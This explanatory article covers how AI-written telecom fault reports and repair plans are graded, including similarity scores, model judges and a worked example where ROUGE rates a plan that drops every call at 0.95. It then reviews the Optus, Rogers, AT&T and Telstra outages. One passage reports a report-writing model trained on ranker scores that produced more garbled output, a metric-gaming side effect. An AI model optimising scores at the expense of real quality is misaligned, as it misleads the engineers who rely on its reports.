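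Zhou and colleagues gave these problems to Qwen3-32B without special training, and it scored 12.6 percent, about what random guessing among eight causes would score (12.5 percent). A much smaller model reached 94.2 percent after they trained it to work through a fixed series of checks before answering. However, the checks use the same limits that define the causes in TeleLogs, such as 40 km/h, so the model may mostly have learned the rules of the simulation. The same method reached 64.7 percent on TelecomTS, a second dataset with measurements from a laboratory network. Zhou and colleagues leave real operator incidents for future work.

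Even a perfect score here would leave most of the repair undecided. If an antenna points too far down, for example, an engineer still has to decide how far to raise it, and raising it too far causes interference in the next cell.

### Choosing one report out of 25

Free-text answers are closer to what an engineer needs, but marking them by hand takes a lot of work. Researchers therefore use software to mark them, and sometimes to choose which answer the engineer sees. *TeleDoCTR* (Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu, 2026) does both. The system, developed at Nokia Bell Labs, reads a trouble ticket and writes a fault report that describes the problem, names a root cause from a list of 88 and proposes a resolution.

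A language model can write a different report each time, so the system writes 25 and keeps one. It produces five at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls how much the model varies its choice of words. Six small ranking models then convert the ticket and every report into lists of 768 numbers. Each ranker compares the ticket's list T with a report's list f by their cosine similarity:

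sim(T, f) = (T · f) / (‖T‖ ‖f‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they have nothing in common. The system averages the six results and returns the report with the highest average. If the rankers give a report 0.50, 0.52, 0.47, 0.55, 0.49 and 0.53, its score is 0.51, and it ranks above a report that averages 0.45.

The rankers learned from tickets and reports that experts had linked, so a high score means that a report resembles those that experts attached to similar tickets. This works well for discarding reports about the wrong equipment. It works less well for a rare fault with the same symptoms as a common one, because the report on the common fault will resemble more of the past examples.

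Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu also trained the writing model to get higher scores from the rankers. The average score rose from 0.48 to 0.53, compared with 0.60 for the experts' own reports. But the reports' wording became less similar to the experts', and the share of garbled output, such as endlessly repeated characters, rose from 1.4 to 3.7 percent. Using garbled reports as bad examples in training reduced that share to 0.7 percent. Any system trained on a model's scores, including Ericsson's planner, could develop side effects that the scores don't reflect, and these will be found only if somebody measures them separately.

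To measure quality, they compared reports on 1,000 tickets with those experts had written. They used ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences, and BERTScore, which also gives credit for words with similar meanings. Choosing the best of 25 reports raised the ROUGE score for the longest shared sequence from 0.246 to 0.309. BERTScore rose from 0.832 to 0.848, but its scale is very compressed, since a general-purpose model with no training on Nokia's tickets already scored 0.800.

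Finally, a larger language model, LLaMA 3.3-70B, graded the two best versions of the system from 0 to 5 and reversed their order. The version that chose among 25 reports had the best text-similarity scores but received only 2.56 for accuracy, while the version that shows the model similar old tickets and asks it follow-up questions received 3.33. Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu attribute this largely to the root cause, which is a label of a few words in a long report. A wrong label hardly affects the similarity score, but it can send the engineer to the wrong repair.

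The judge also gave the less accurate version 4.03 for clarity. Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu report no grading by engineers, so we don't know whether people who repair base stations would agree with either ranking.

### A plan that scores 0.95 and drops every call

A similarity score can favour a dangerous plan. Suppose a base station's baseband unit, which processes the signals for all its cells, needs restarting. The reference plan has eight steps, and a second plan covers the same steps in other words.

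| Step | Reference plan | Reworded plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that the alarm is still active. | Confirm the fault persists. |
| 2 | Check that nobody else is working at the site. | Look up any planned visits. |
| 3 | Save the current configuration of the baseband unit. | Back up the settings. |
| 4 | Divert traffic to the neighbouring cells. | Move users to nearby cells. |
| 5 | Restart the baseband unit and wait ten minutes. | Reboot the baseband unit; allow ten minutes. |
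| 6 | Check that the alarm has cleared. | Verify that the alarm is gone. |
| 7 | Make a test call through the site. | Place a trial call. |
| 8 | If the alarm returns, send an engineer to the site. | If the fault recurs, dispatch a crew. |

If a model copies the reference plan but leaves out step 4, the restart cuts off every call on the site, including any emergency call. All the phones then try to reconnect through the neighbouring cells at once.

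The simplest version of ROUGE doubles the number of words that two texts share and divides by the total number of words in both. The reference has 61 words. The plan without the diversion has 55, all of them in the reference, so its score is 2 × 55 / (55 + 61) = 0.95. The reworded plan has 42 words and shares 17 with the reference, so its score is 2 × 17 / (42 + 61) = 0.33. This measure therefore rates the plan that drops every call as nearly perfect and the sound plan as poor. For comparison, the best version of TeleDoCTR averaged 0.39.

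BERTScore would give the reworded plan a higher score, because it treats "reboot" and "restart" as close in meaning. But it would lower the incomplete plan's score only slightly, since nine tenths of the reference text is still there. A groundedness check would pass the incomplete plan too. Exact matching would correctly reject the incomplete plan, but it would also reject the reworded one.

Scores that depend on a reference plan can help an operator compare systems on old faults. The operator can't use them to check a model's draft for a new fault on a live network, because that fault has no reference plan yet.

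### When another model does the marking

A language model can grade an answer without relying on its wording, and even without a reference answer. In August 2026, Sengupta, Chatzimiltis and colleagues tried this in *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis*. They tested three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on three sets of 100 questions about standards, faults and technical concepts. The models had no documents or tools to consult.

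Three larger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, marked every answer correct or incorrect. Each judge received the question, the answer with its explanation, and a reference answer. Its instructions were to rely mainly on its own knowledge of telecoms and treat the reference as a guide. A judge can therefore accept a sound answer that differs from the reference, which exact matching would reject. It can also accept a wrong answer if it picked up the same mistake in training as the model that gave the answer.

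On the fault questions, the judges passed 90.0 percent of Claude Haiku's answers, 95.3 percent of Gemini Flash-Lite's and 98.3 percent of GPT-5.4 Mini's. The same models scored between 47.0 and 56.3 percent on the questions about standards. Perhaps the fault questions were easy, or the judges were more likely to pass a plausible but wrong diagnosis than a wrong fact about a standard.

Sengupta and colleagues measured how often two judges gave the same mark, and the averages ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 across the nine combinations of model and question set. As they point out, this shows that the judges are consistent with one another, but not that they are correct. They plan to compare the judges with human experts in future work, but for now the level of agreement is unknown.

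The agreement figures are limited even as a measure of consistency. The judges agreed 98 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 Mini's fault answers, but they also passed about 98 percent of those answers. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would have agreed with the others about as often, so simple agreement doesn't distinguish careful judges from careless ones when nearly all the answers pass.

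The judges disagreed most on Claude Haiku's fault answers. GPT-5.5 passed 82 of the 100, while the Gemini judges passed about 94 each and agreed with each other on 98. GPT-5.5 therefore rejected roughly a dozen answers that the Gemini judges accepted. Sengupta and colleagues attribute this to a difference in grading style between the two providers. That may be true, but some of the dozen could also be wrong diagnoses, and the quickest way to find out would be for an engineer to read them. A majority vote wouldn't help, because the two Gemini judges would outvote GPT-5.5 on these answers.

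TeleCom-Bench provides some evidence that model judges agree with people. Xiao and colleagues also used a panel of three model judges to grade answers to its open-ended knowledge questions. They report that the panel's agreement with human experts was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is a good result, but the panel graded answers to questions like "What is the difference between these two planning functions?" and did not grade the repair plans.

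The August results also do not cover whole plans, because Sengupta and colleagues limited each model to two lines of explanation and a one-line answer. "Restart the baseband unit" would fit and might well be correct. The traffic diversion, the order of the steps and the rollback would not fit, so the judges could not assess them.

### What a model grader can screen for

A model grader can still save engineers time if it screens plans before they review them, sending rejected plans back for redrafting and leaving approval of the rest to the engineers. It can look for plans that address a different alarm from the one in the ticket, steps that contradict each other, back-out sections that contain only "undo the changes", and vague instructions such as "resolve all related alarms". Ordinary software should check that commands exist and that values are within their permitted ranges, since these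 checks don't require a language model and a simple program will give the same answer every time.

The grader's results depend heavily on the questions it is given. A model may well rate the eight-step plan as good without its diversion, but it will probably detect the omission if asked whether the plan moves traffic away before every restart. An engineer has to know that this question is necessary and write it down, and the list of questions will be incomplete for the same reasons that procedures are.

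A grader can't check a plan against information it doesn't have. The complete plan moves users to the neighbouring cells, which is right unless one of those cells is already down. A grader that sees only the text of the plan can't detect such an outage. Giving it live alarms and the work schedule would help, as long as the entries are up to date. A pass means only that the grader found no problem with the plan, so the repair may still fail.

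Before relying on a grader even as a filter, an operator should test it on plans with known defects. Engineers could take 100 sound plans, remove one essential step from each and count how many the grader passes. If it passes 20, the engineers who review plans afterwards should expect about one in five such omissions to reach them. The test should also include the intact plans, because a grader that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The test doesn't measure how well the grader catches kinds of omissions that the engineers didn't plant.

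## Optus 2025: three reviewers missed a missing step

On 18 September 2025, a procedure that lacked an essential step blocked emergency calls on the Australian network Optus. Three engineers had reviewed and approved it, and several later checks that could have caught the mistake didn't. The outage is discouraging evidence about how well review works, but it doesn't show how well language models write plans, because people chose the procedure.

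Optus had outsourced this part of its network operations to Nokia. After the outage, the Optus board asked Kerry Schott, a business executive, to investigate, and published her review in December 2025. She counted at least ten mistakes at the two companies. TelSoc, an Australian telecoms association, republished detailed reports from the trade newsletter CommsDay on her findings. iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia* quotes the account Optus gave to a Senate inquiry.

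### How the diversion went missing

The job was to upgrade the software on 18 firewalls, which filter the traffic between parts of a network. The first 15 upgrades went well, according to *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a post on Surfing Complexity, Lorin Hochstein's blog about software failures. The sixteenth firewall was at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia.

Planning for the upgrade of an Internet Exchange (IX) firewall began on 5 August. Engineers can normally upgrade this type of firewall without first isolating it from the network, and they had upgraded six others that way in the same programme, one as recently as 4 September. This time, an Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate the firewall "to err on the side of caution". Some core network engineers who should have attended the planning meeting on 8 September were absent.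 The engineer checked the idea with a colleague and approved it a week later.

To isolate the firewall, engineers had to lock a session border gateway, a system that voice calls pass through. A soft lock blocks only new calls, and a hard lock also ends existing ones. Engineers therefore have to divert traffic before applying either lock. They do this in the evolved packet gateway, a part of the core network that otherwise keeps directing calls to the locked equipment. In its change request, Optus asked Nokia to lock the session border gateway but did not clearly ask for the diversion.

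On 17 September, Nokia staff chose a 2022 method of procedure instead of a newer one that engineers had used at the same exchange a few weeks earlier. The 2022 document included the lock but not the diversion, and three Nokia colleagues reviewed it without noticing the omission. Nokia confirmed with Optus that it should lock the gateway. It also announced that the work would go ahead that night, but received no response.

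Nokia could have done the upgrade safely without locking the gateway, as in the six earlier upgrades, or by diverting the traffic before locking it. The approved plan was to lock the gateway without diverting the traffic.

### Fourteen hours of failed emergency calls

Most of the times below come from Optus's timeline for the Senate, as published in Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage*. EFTM (2025) gives the times of the first two incident tickets. Triple Zero (000) is Australia's emergency number.

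| Time in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.17am | Nokia applies the soft lock |
| 12.18am | The first Triple Zero call fails |
| 12.20am | Nokia opens a ticket after a spike in its monitoring graphs |
| 12.47am | Optus opens its own ticket |
| 2.10am | Nokia completes the hard lock |
| 10.13am | The first of five customers reports that Triple Zero doesn't work |
| 1.15pm | The South Australian ambulance service warns Optus |
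| 1.51pm | Optus declares a major incident |
| 2.31pm | Nokia unlocks the gateway |
| 2.34pm | Optus confirms with test calls that Triple Zero works again |

Nokia had scheduled the firewall upgrade itself for the following night. Without the ambulance service's warning, the gateway might have stayed locked for a whole day. Schott noted that the decision to split the work over two nights was also unexplained. Had Nokia done all the work in one night, the lock would have lasted about six hours.

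Ordinary calls failed only briefly, because phones registered again through other gateways. An emergency call needs a fresh registration each time. When the gateway didn't respond, the phone had to select another gateway, another radio technology or another operator's network. Phones are supposed to "camp on" any available network for an emergency call, but most did not.

Schott's review points to a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying before it looks for an alternative. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 after the regulator raised concerns about one Google phone that could not reconnect after a failed emergency call. Other Australian operators use 150 to 600 seconds. The short timer appears to have made camping on less likely, although the review recommends further investigation into why camping on failed. In laboratory tests, some phones also wasted time searching for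 a 3G network, which Australia has shut down. Even successful calls often took 40 to 60 seconds to connect.

So the damage depended on phone software and a timer as well as on the procedure. A reviewer who noticed that the diversion was missing might still have assumed that calls would automatically go through another gateway, which would have been correct for ordinary calls.

Attempts to call Triple Zero through the affected part of the network came from 605 phone numbers. Some may have belonged to automatic devices, such as the boxes that hold public defibrillators. Calls from 84 of the numbers connected by another path within Optus, and calls from 66 connected through Telstra or TPG, two other operators. The remaining 455, or 75 percent, failed to get through, about one every two minutes. Some accounts, including part of CommsDay's own coverage, mistakenly give 605 as the number of failures.

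Sources also differ on whether the outage is linked to two deaths or four. The figure of four dates from the first days. Optus staff phoned affected customers to check on them and heard of two deaths that evening and a third the next day. Police in Western Australia then reported a fourth. But in December, Schott linked two deaths to the outage, according to The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review*. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) also reports two, while iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court*, about the same lawsuit, still reports four.

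Part of the difference may come from the list of 631 customers that Optus was using in the first days. It included many whose calls had connected, so a death among them did not necessarily follow a failed call. Even where a call did fail, it is hard to know whether an ambulance would have arrived in time. Reuters issued a correction in December saying that the outage was linked to four deaths, not that it led to them.

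### What would have exposed the error at each check

To catch the missing step, the three Nokia reviewers needed to compare the old procedure with the newer one, or find out where calls would go while the gateway was locked. Comparing the procedure with Optus's change request would not have helped much, because the request didn't clearly mention the diversion either. If all three made that comparison, their reviews were little more useful than one. They also had less than a day, since Nokia chose the document on 17 September and began work just after midnight. Nokia did ask Optus whether to lock the gateway, and Optus said yes, but that left open what would happen to the traffic.

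A groundedness check would have passed a plan based on the 2022 document, because that document was a genuine procedure. Trying the procedure on test equipment, as nuclear plants do with theirs, might have revealed the missing step, but only if someone had placed an emergency call during the trial.

Nokia rated the work as having "no impact". A soft lock stops new calls, so anyone who compared the rating with the command should have seen the conflict. Nokia also classified the change as urgent, although planning had taken six weeks. Because it was rated both "no impact" and urgent, the change skipped a deeper engineering review. Ordinary software could have helped by rejecting a "no impact" rating for any change that locks equipment carrying calls. A risk rating also let a dangerous change through at the Canadian operator Rogers in 2022.

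Optus's equipment database also labelled the firewall as low risk, which kept the work away from the senior change board. That rating may have been reasonable for a device that engineers normally upgrade without isolating it, but it no longer fitted once the plan included locking the gateway. To see this, the board's staff would have needed a list of the services that depended on the gateway, including emergency calls from South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. A risk rating should cover both the equipment and the planned action.

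The alerts gave engineers their first chance to limit the damage. Nokia's engineers dismissed the first one as a side effect of the planned work. Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the firewall work had caused theirs, but nobody investigated further. Both teams were right to connect the alerts with the work, and they could expect a brief rise in failed calls while phones registered again. But the failures continued, and the alerts did not show that these were emergency calls. A breakdown by number dialled would have shown this. The procedure could also have required engineers to unlock the gateway if failures lasted more than, say, ten minutes. If Nokia had unlocked it when Optus opened its ticket at 12.47am, the outage would have lasted half an hour.

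After the change, engineers checked the call failure rate but missed that it was rising when it should have been falling. They needed to see the current rate next to the rate from before the lock, with a limit above which they had to roll back. A test call to Triple Zero from South Australia would have been a more direct check. An ordinary test call, like the one in the eight-step plan for restarting a baseband unit, would have gone through without revealing the fault.

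One emergency test call might not have been enough either, since a quarter of callers got through. If test phones had the same chance, three calls would all have succeeded only about 2 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). This assumes independent results, so the tests should use different models of phone. Information Age's *Deadly wrong Optus grilled over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that since 1 November 2025, Australian operators have had to test Triple Zero during upgrades and maintenance and report outages in real time, or face fines of up to A$30 million.

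Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in individual states. Separate figures for each state would have exposed them only if the data included the failed calls. When Optus asked Nokia that afternoon for a list of failed calls, Nokia found none, because the calls had never reached the part of the core network that normally records them. Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls nationally, could not see the failed calls either, and told the Senate inquiry that it had no evidence of missed or failed calls at its end, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Optus needed to compare the emergency calls that phones attempted in each state with those that Telstra answered. It has since set up a team to monitor Triple Zero calls, according to iTnews' *Singtel open to selling "meaningful minority stake" in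 Optus*.

Five customers correctly reported the fault during the day. Call centre staff followed a script with a question about immediate danger, and they didn't pass the reports on. If the script had included a question about whether Triple Zero itself had failed and an instruction to alert the network team, the outage could have ended about three hours earlier.

### Careless engineers or a plan that made sense at the time?

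Schott concludes that only "a lack of care about a critical service" and poor discipline in following procedure can explain the mistakes. In her view, the processes and controls existed, but staff did not follow them or carried them out badly. Stephen Rue, Optus's chief executive, had made a similar argument at a Senate hearing in November, calling the outage "totally personnel failure" and denying it was a failure of design or control. In the first days after the outage, he had blamed a technical failure and said there had been no alarms.

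Hochstein objects that the engineer who carried out the change did exactly what the approved procedure required, and he especially criticizes Schott for counting this as a separate mistake. He thinks the review is full of hindsight, since a graph is easy to point at afterwards. To prevent a repeat, he argues, investigators have to find out why the graph did not stand out that night and why "no impact" seemed the right rating to the person who entered it. Schott writes that Nokia chose the 2022 procedure "for reasons that are unclear", and Hochstein thinks the investigation should have pursued those reasons.

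He fairly admits that Schott may not have had access to the people who knew the answers, but this also weakens her conclusion. If she doesn't know why Nokia chose the old document, she can't rule out causes other than carelessness. For instance, the 2022 procedure might have appeared first in a search, or its title might have matched the change request better than the newer one's.

Hochstein goes too far when he claims that none of the ten mistakes involved failing to follow a process. Required engineers missed the planning meeting. Optus says that the correct process is to redirect traffic before applying a lock, and Rue testified that staff had skipped control steps. The alerts also support Schott more than Hochstein allows. Their ambiguity explains why an engineer might wait a few minutes, but not why nobody returned to a rising failure rate for the rest of the night.

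Even so, the published facts fit Hochstein's reading better, particularly for the planning and the review. The Optus engineer isolated the firewall out of caution, which is hard to call careless. Optus had shortened the emergency timer to help callers whose phones could not reconnect. The national monitoring, the low-risk label and the customer service script were all in place before that night, and more careful engineers would have had the same blind spots. Rue's claim that this was not a control failure is therefore hard to accept.

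Carelessness may still have played a part, since Schott had access to evidence that outsiders have not seen. But telling the next three reviewers to be more careful would help little if they got the same documents, the same vague request and less than a day to read them.

Schott's review is also less focused on individuals than its harshest sentences suggest. She criticises Optus's weak risk management and its dealings with Nokia, and she recommends a small, trained crisis team in place of a manual of more than 40 pages. Hochstein praises the sections on contracts and incident management. Schott has also described a problem that more discipline among firewall engineers would not solve. In February 2026, she told the Senate inquiry that Australia's emergency call system had not kept pace with the move from 2G and 3G to newer networks, as Lynch (2026) reports in *CommsDay Story of the Week*.

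### Who is being held responsible

So far, most of the legal responsibility has fallen on the operator. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecoms regulator, sued Optus Mobile in the Federal Court on 30 July 2026. ACMA (2026) alleges 1,005 breaches of the duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the point where the service receives them. The allegations concern the failed calls, regardless of who chose the procedure. ACMA does not break down the total, but it can exceed the number of callers because some people may have called more than once and one failed call may breach both duties.

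The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total. The court would set the amount it considers appropriate overall, which could be much lower. Optus companies paid more than A$12 million after an outage in November 2023, and ACMA gives the recurrence as one reason for going to court this time.

At last report, Optus said it was reviewing the claims and would respond in due course, according to The Business Times' *Australian regulator commences court proceedings against Singtel's Optus* (2026). It could not yet estimate the penalty. The allegations remain unproven unless Optus admits them or the court upholds them. Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026) reports another, apparently separate outage six weeks after the case began.

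Optus has publicly accepted responsibility for the 2025 outage rather than trying to pass the blame to Nokia. Days after the outage, Rue said that Optus was "accountable" for its own network, as reported in iTnews' *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade*. Optus (2026) repeated in May that it "accepts full accountability". Both companies contributed to the error. According to RNZ's (2025) summary of the review, Optus gave incorrect instructions and Nokia selected and approved the wrong method. The court case names only Optus Mobile. The clearest consequence for Nokia is that Optus has sped up its plan to take the outsourced network work back in-house, which it had intended to do by May 2027.

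Optus may penalise some of the individuals. Its chairman, John Arthur, promised measures from "financial penalties through to termination in appropriate cases", according to Capital Brief's *Review into Optus Triple Zero outage finds at least ten mistakes*. Schott thought that replacing the chief executive at the start of a large reform programme would not help. Wilson (2025) argues in *Optus report whitewashes Australia’s emergency phone breakdowns*, on the World Socialist Web Site, that the report's main purpose is to absolve management.

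Punishing engineers could make review worse. Schott noted poor morale in the offshore operations and suggested it might discourage staff from challenging errors. Before the outage, people at Optus had doubts about the change but did not escalate them. A reviewer who fears losing their job over a mistake may be more careful but also slower to admit that an approved change is going wrong.

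## Rogers, AT&T, Telstra and Amazon: when a change gets too little scrutiny

No company can examine every change to a live system with equal care, so each needs a way to decide how much checking a change gets. At Optus, the firewall job skipped a deeper review partly because it was wrongly rated "no impact". Rogers, AT&T, Telstra and Amazon have also had outages after work that got less scrutiny than it needed, though for different reasons.

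### Rogers deletes a filter

In July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers was upgrading its IP core, the central routers that carried data for both its mobile and fixed-line customers. Routers forward data and exchange information about available routes. The distribution routers at the edge of the core held far more internet routes than the core routers could handle, and a filter kept most of those routes from reaching the core routers.

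Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian telecoms regulator, traces the outage to the deletion of this filter. Staff deleted it from the first distribution router at 4.43am on 8 July to clean up the configuration files. Parts of the core began to fail within two minutes. By 4.58am the flood of routes had exceeded the memory of all the core routers, and they crashed. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Rogers did not finish restoring it until about 7am the next day.

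Many of them could not call 911, the North American emergency number. The base stations stayed on the air while the core network was down, so phones, apart from some newer models, did not automatically switch to another operator's network for emergency calls. Optus customers had a similar problem in 2025.

Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Its engineers normally reached the routers through a management network, but that network depended on the IP core, which had failed. Many employees couldn't phone each other either, because they were Rogers customers, and the company had to send out competitors' SIM cards. Rogers had also made several changes in the same maintenance window, so engineers did not know which one to reverse, and they looked at the core routers first. A rollback step is of little use if the change can cut off the engineer who has to carry it out.

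The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the first phase as high risk and later ones as medium. The rating fell to low for the sixth phase because the company's algorithm reduced the risk rating after earlier successes. With a low rating, staff did not have to test the change in a lab, get approval from more senior people or review it further. Xona Partners considered this contrary to industry practice, which treats such a change to a routing filter as high risk and requires a lab test first.

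At Rogers, a lab test, a senior approval and an extra examination all depended on one number, so a mistake in that number removed all three safeguards. An audit of the new settings was still in place, but it didn't flag the deletion.

Even without a reviewer, a limit on the number of routes that a core router accepts would have stopped the deletion from crashing the core. Rogers has since added such limits.

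### What five successes are worth

Past success is some evidence that a change is safe. An engineer who has made the same change on five identical routers has learned something about the sixth, but five successes are weak evidence even when the routers are identical.

Suppose each phase has the same chance p of causing an outage. The chance that five phases in a row go well is (1 − p)⁵. If p is 20 percent, which is very risky, all five will still go well about a third of the time. Even if p is 45 percent, they will all go well about one time in 20. To show with the usual 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 percent, Rogers would have needed about 300 successful phases in a row.

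The record at Rogers was weaker still as evidence because engineers had carried out the earlier phases with the filter in place. Those phases couldn't show what would happen when the sixth removed it, and the filter may have contributed to their success. The 15 successful firewall upgrades at Optus were equally poor evidence about the sixteenth, because engineers used a different procedure for it.

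Past success also doesn't affect how much damage a failure would do. The same 12 million customers depended on the core routers before the sixth phase as before the first. An algorithm that combines likelihood and consequence into one rating can let a good record hide the potential damage, much as the "low risk" label on the Optus firewall hid the fact that emergency calls depended on the gateway.

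Rogers has since written a new algorithm for rating the risk of changes. It would put the deletion in a "restricted" class, rate it as high risk and require a stricter audit and more senior approval. This is only partly reassuring, because Rogers designed the algorithm after the outage and knew which change it had to catch. The published review redacts the details of the calculation, and Xona Partners caution that only use will show how good the algorithm is. It is promising that a lab test can now lower a change's rating. This is a better reason to lower it than earlier successes because the test involves the change itself, although the result is less reliable the more the lab differs from the live network.

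An operator that lets a model write repair plans will soon face the same temptation, because after 200 good plans for power alarms, reviewing the next one as carefully as the first will seem wasteful. That record is some reason to trust the next plan if it deals with the same alarm on the same equipment and comes from the same version of the model, but it is very little reason to trust the first plan that restarts a baseband unit.

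### AT&T's missing peer review

AT&T's procedures for adding equipment to its US mobile network required peer review, a check by a colleague, but no colleague reviewed the change an employee made at 2.42am Central time on 22 February 2024. During a routine maintenance window, the employee put a new, wrongly configured network element into service to add capacity.

The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) reports that equipment further along then passed the error deeper into the network. This triggered "protect mode", an automatic response that cuts connections to stop a fault from spreading. At 2.45am, all of AT&T's mobile users lost voice and 5G data service. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls. Over 25,000 calls to 911 failed. Phones could not reach 911 through AT&T's towers, but they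 could if they had attached to another operator's tower.

Engineers needed almost two hours to reverse the change, but full recovery took at least 12 hours. When the network came back, all the disconnected phones tried to register at once and overwhelmed the registration systems. AT&T gave priority to FirstNet, the network for the emergency services, and restored its infrastructure by 5am. Registrations for everyone else returned to normal only at about 12.30pm, and some calls failed even after that. Even if a rollback plan correctly states that the new equipment can be removed in ten minutes, the outage can last half a day longer.

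According to the FCC, one employee created the incorrect configuration and another loaded it into the network. The second employee could have stopped the job, but AT&T had no adequate control to ensure that someone had approved it first. The FCC doesn't explain why nobody reviewed the configuration. Perhaps staff forgot, or thought that adding capacity at night was too routine to need a review.

The FCC believes that adequate peer review should have prevented the AT&T outage. There is reason for doubt, because three Nokia reviewers missed the Optus error, but AT&T's mistake was probably easier to find. A wrong setting, unlike a missing step, is on the page, and a reviewer can compare it with the company's design rules. It is hard to be more certain because the FCC does not disclose what the wrong setting was.

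The FCC also faults AT&T's testing. Lab tests had not revealed the wrong configuration or its possible effect on the wider network. Any tests after installation were also inadequate. An adequate test at that stage could hardly have prevented an outage that began within three minutes, but it could have helped engineers find the cause sooner.

The FCC concludes that AT&T would have had no outage if the next network element had had the right controls. At Rogers, too, a safeguard on neighbouring equipment would have contained the error. Within 48 hours, AT&T had searched its network for elements without these controls and added them where they were missing. A reviewer should therefore look for mistakes in a plan and also ask what would stop a mistake that everyone has missed.

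AT&T has also made its peer review harder to skip. Maintenance now can't start until someone confirms that the required reviews are complete. The FCC wants it to be a general principle that it "should not be possible to load" changes that don't meet a company's own procedures and industry best practice. A lock like this shows that somebody approved the work, but not that they read it. For model-written plans, it would also have to tie the approval to the exact text. Otherwise an engineer could approve one draft, ask the model for a small correction and run the new draft without review.

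In its later notice to the industry, the FCC noted that the best practices that could have prevented or limited the outage had been in place for almost a decade or longer. It also wrote that missing peer reviews and management approvals had contributed to other recent outages.

### Telstra and the year 2006

On 8 July 2026, part of the Australian operator Telstra's mobile network began using a date in November 2006. Telstra had given the work that caused this its highest risk rating, but the review of that work was still poor.

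The equipment in a mobile network needs to keep the same date and time, which it gets from servers that use the Network Time Protocol (NTP). These servers form a hierarchy with a reference clock at the top, such as an atomic clock or a GPS receiver. Each level below takes its time from the level above. Equipment at the bottom compares several servers, so it should be able to ignore one faulty clock.

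Telstra's original design took the time from Australia's National Measurement Institute. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), an external review that Telstra commissioned, shows how three later changes undermined that design.

| Date | Change | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Telstra replaces old timing equipment and allows servers to take the time from any other server they find | No evidence that staff knew about or investigated the risk that servers would end up confirming each other's time |
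| October 2025 | The Melbourne server keeps losing its source in Sydney, so staff connect it to a GPS card | No evidence of a design review; no ticket to find the underlying fault |
| July 2026 | Engineers replace the Melbourne chassis, the unit that houses the server, to fix a power supply | Rated level 5, the highest risk; no prechecks, inadequate technical review, local approval only |

The GPS card lacked an important software update. GPS satellites broadcast the current week number, which resets to zero every 1,024 weeks, or almost 20 years. It last reset in April 2019. A receiver with outdated software can misidentify the current 1,024-week cycle when it restarts. The card's supplier had published bulletins about the problem, but according to Information Age, Telstra's technicians repeatedly ignored them.

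When the chassis came back on at 2.50am, the card restarted with a date 1,024 weeks in the past. The vote among the servers should have rejected this date. But since 2020 the servers had been able to take the time from one another, so sources that looked independent were passing on the time from Melbourne, and soon the majority gave the year as 2006.

At about 4am, the systems that manage phones' connections began to reset, and the remaining capacity was too small for everyone to reconnect. Telstra had restored service for most customers on monthly contracts by 12.12pm, but it was still fixing leftover problems on 11 July. More than 600 emergency calls failed, and the external investigation later found eight more, as reported in SBS News' *Independent review finds Telstra failed to prioritise systems behind major network outage* (2026). Telstra says its welfare checks found no adverse outcomes.

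The level 5 rating did not help. Technology Audit Partners do not list the checks it was supposed to trigger, but they explain why a thorough review would have been difficult. Telstra had too few engineers who knew enough about timing to do the work and also review each other's. It had no central record of how the servers were set up, so a reviewer could not have looked up whether the GPS card was in use or which software it ran. A model asked to draft the procedure would not have found this information in its documents either, and only a read-only step on the equipment itself would have provided it.

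The reviewers think the underlying reason is that Telstra had underrated the timing system as a whole. They use the term "sovereign functions" for services that an entire network relies on, such as routing, address lookup and timing. Spare servers don't protect such a function, because an error can spread to them too. Telstra hadn't classed timing as a sovereign function, and nobody clearly owned it. Telstra accepts in *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage* that this was the main cause. The individual job had the right rating, but Telstra had staffed, documented and funded the timing system as a minor one.

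The change of October 2025 deserves at least as much attention as the one that set off the outage, because it was a typical repair. A server kept raising alarms about a lost source, so staff gave it another source. The repair might well have passed a check that the alarm had cleared. But it left the fault in Sydney's connection unexplained and put an outdated card high in the hierarchy, where it did no visible harm for nine months. A model that drafts plans from alarms could easily suggest this kind of repair. A reviewer would have to ask why the first source keeps failing and what else will depend on the second.

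*Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards* (Davis, 2026) reports that Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, said the team had followed the relevant procedure. Technology Audit Partners found that the procedure was insufficient for this change. A team can follow a procedure that is insufficient, as happened at Optus.

After the work, nobody checked whether the server was giving the right time. Looking at the date would have taken seconds, and staff would then have had more than an hour to disconnect the server before the first resets. The error was already spreading during that hour, so the check might not have prevented all the damage, but the operations centre would at least have known where to look. Support staff could find no information about the night's change or whom to call about it. Alarms from the timing system did not appear on the standard monitoring screens,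 and the two main timing engineers had started a compulsory rest period by the time anyone knew about the problem. Technology Audit Partners recommend that every method of procedure include a check that the equipment is doing its job again.

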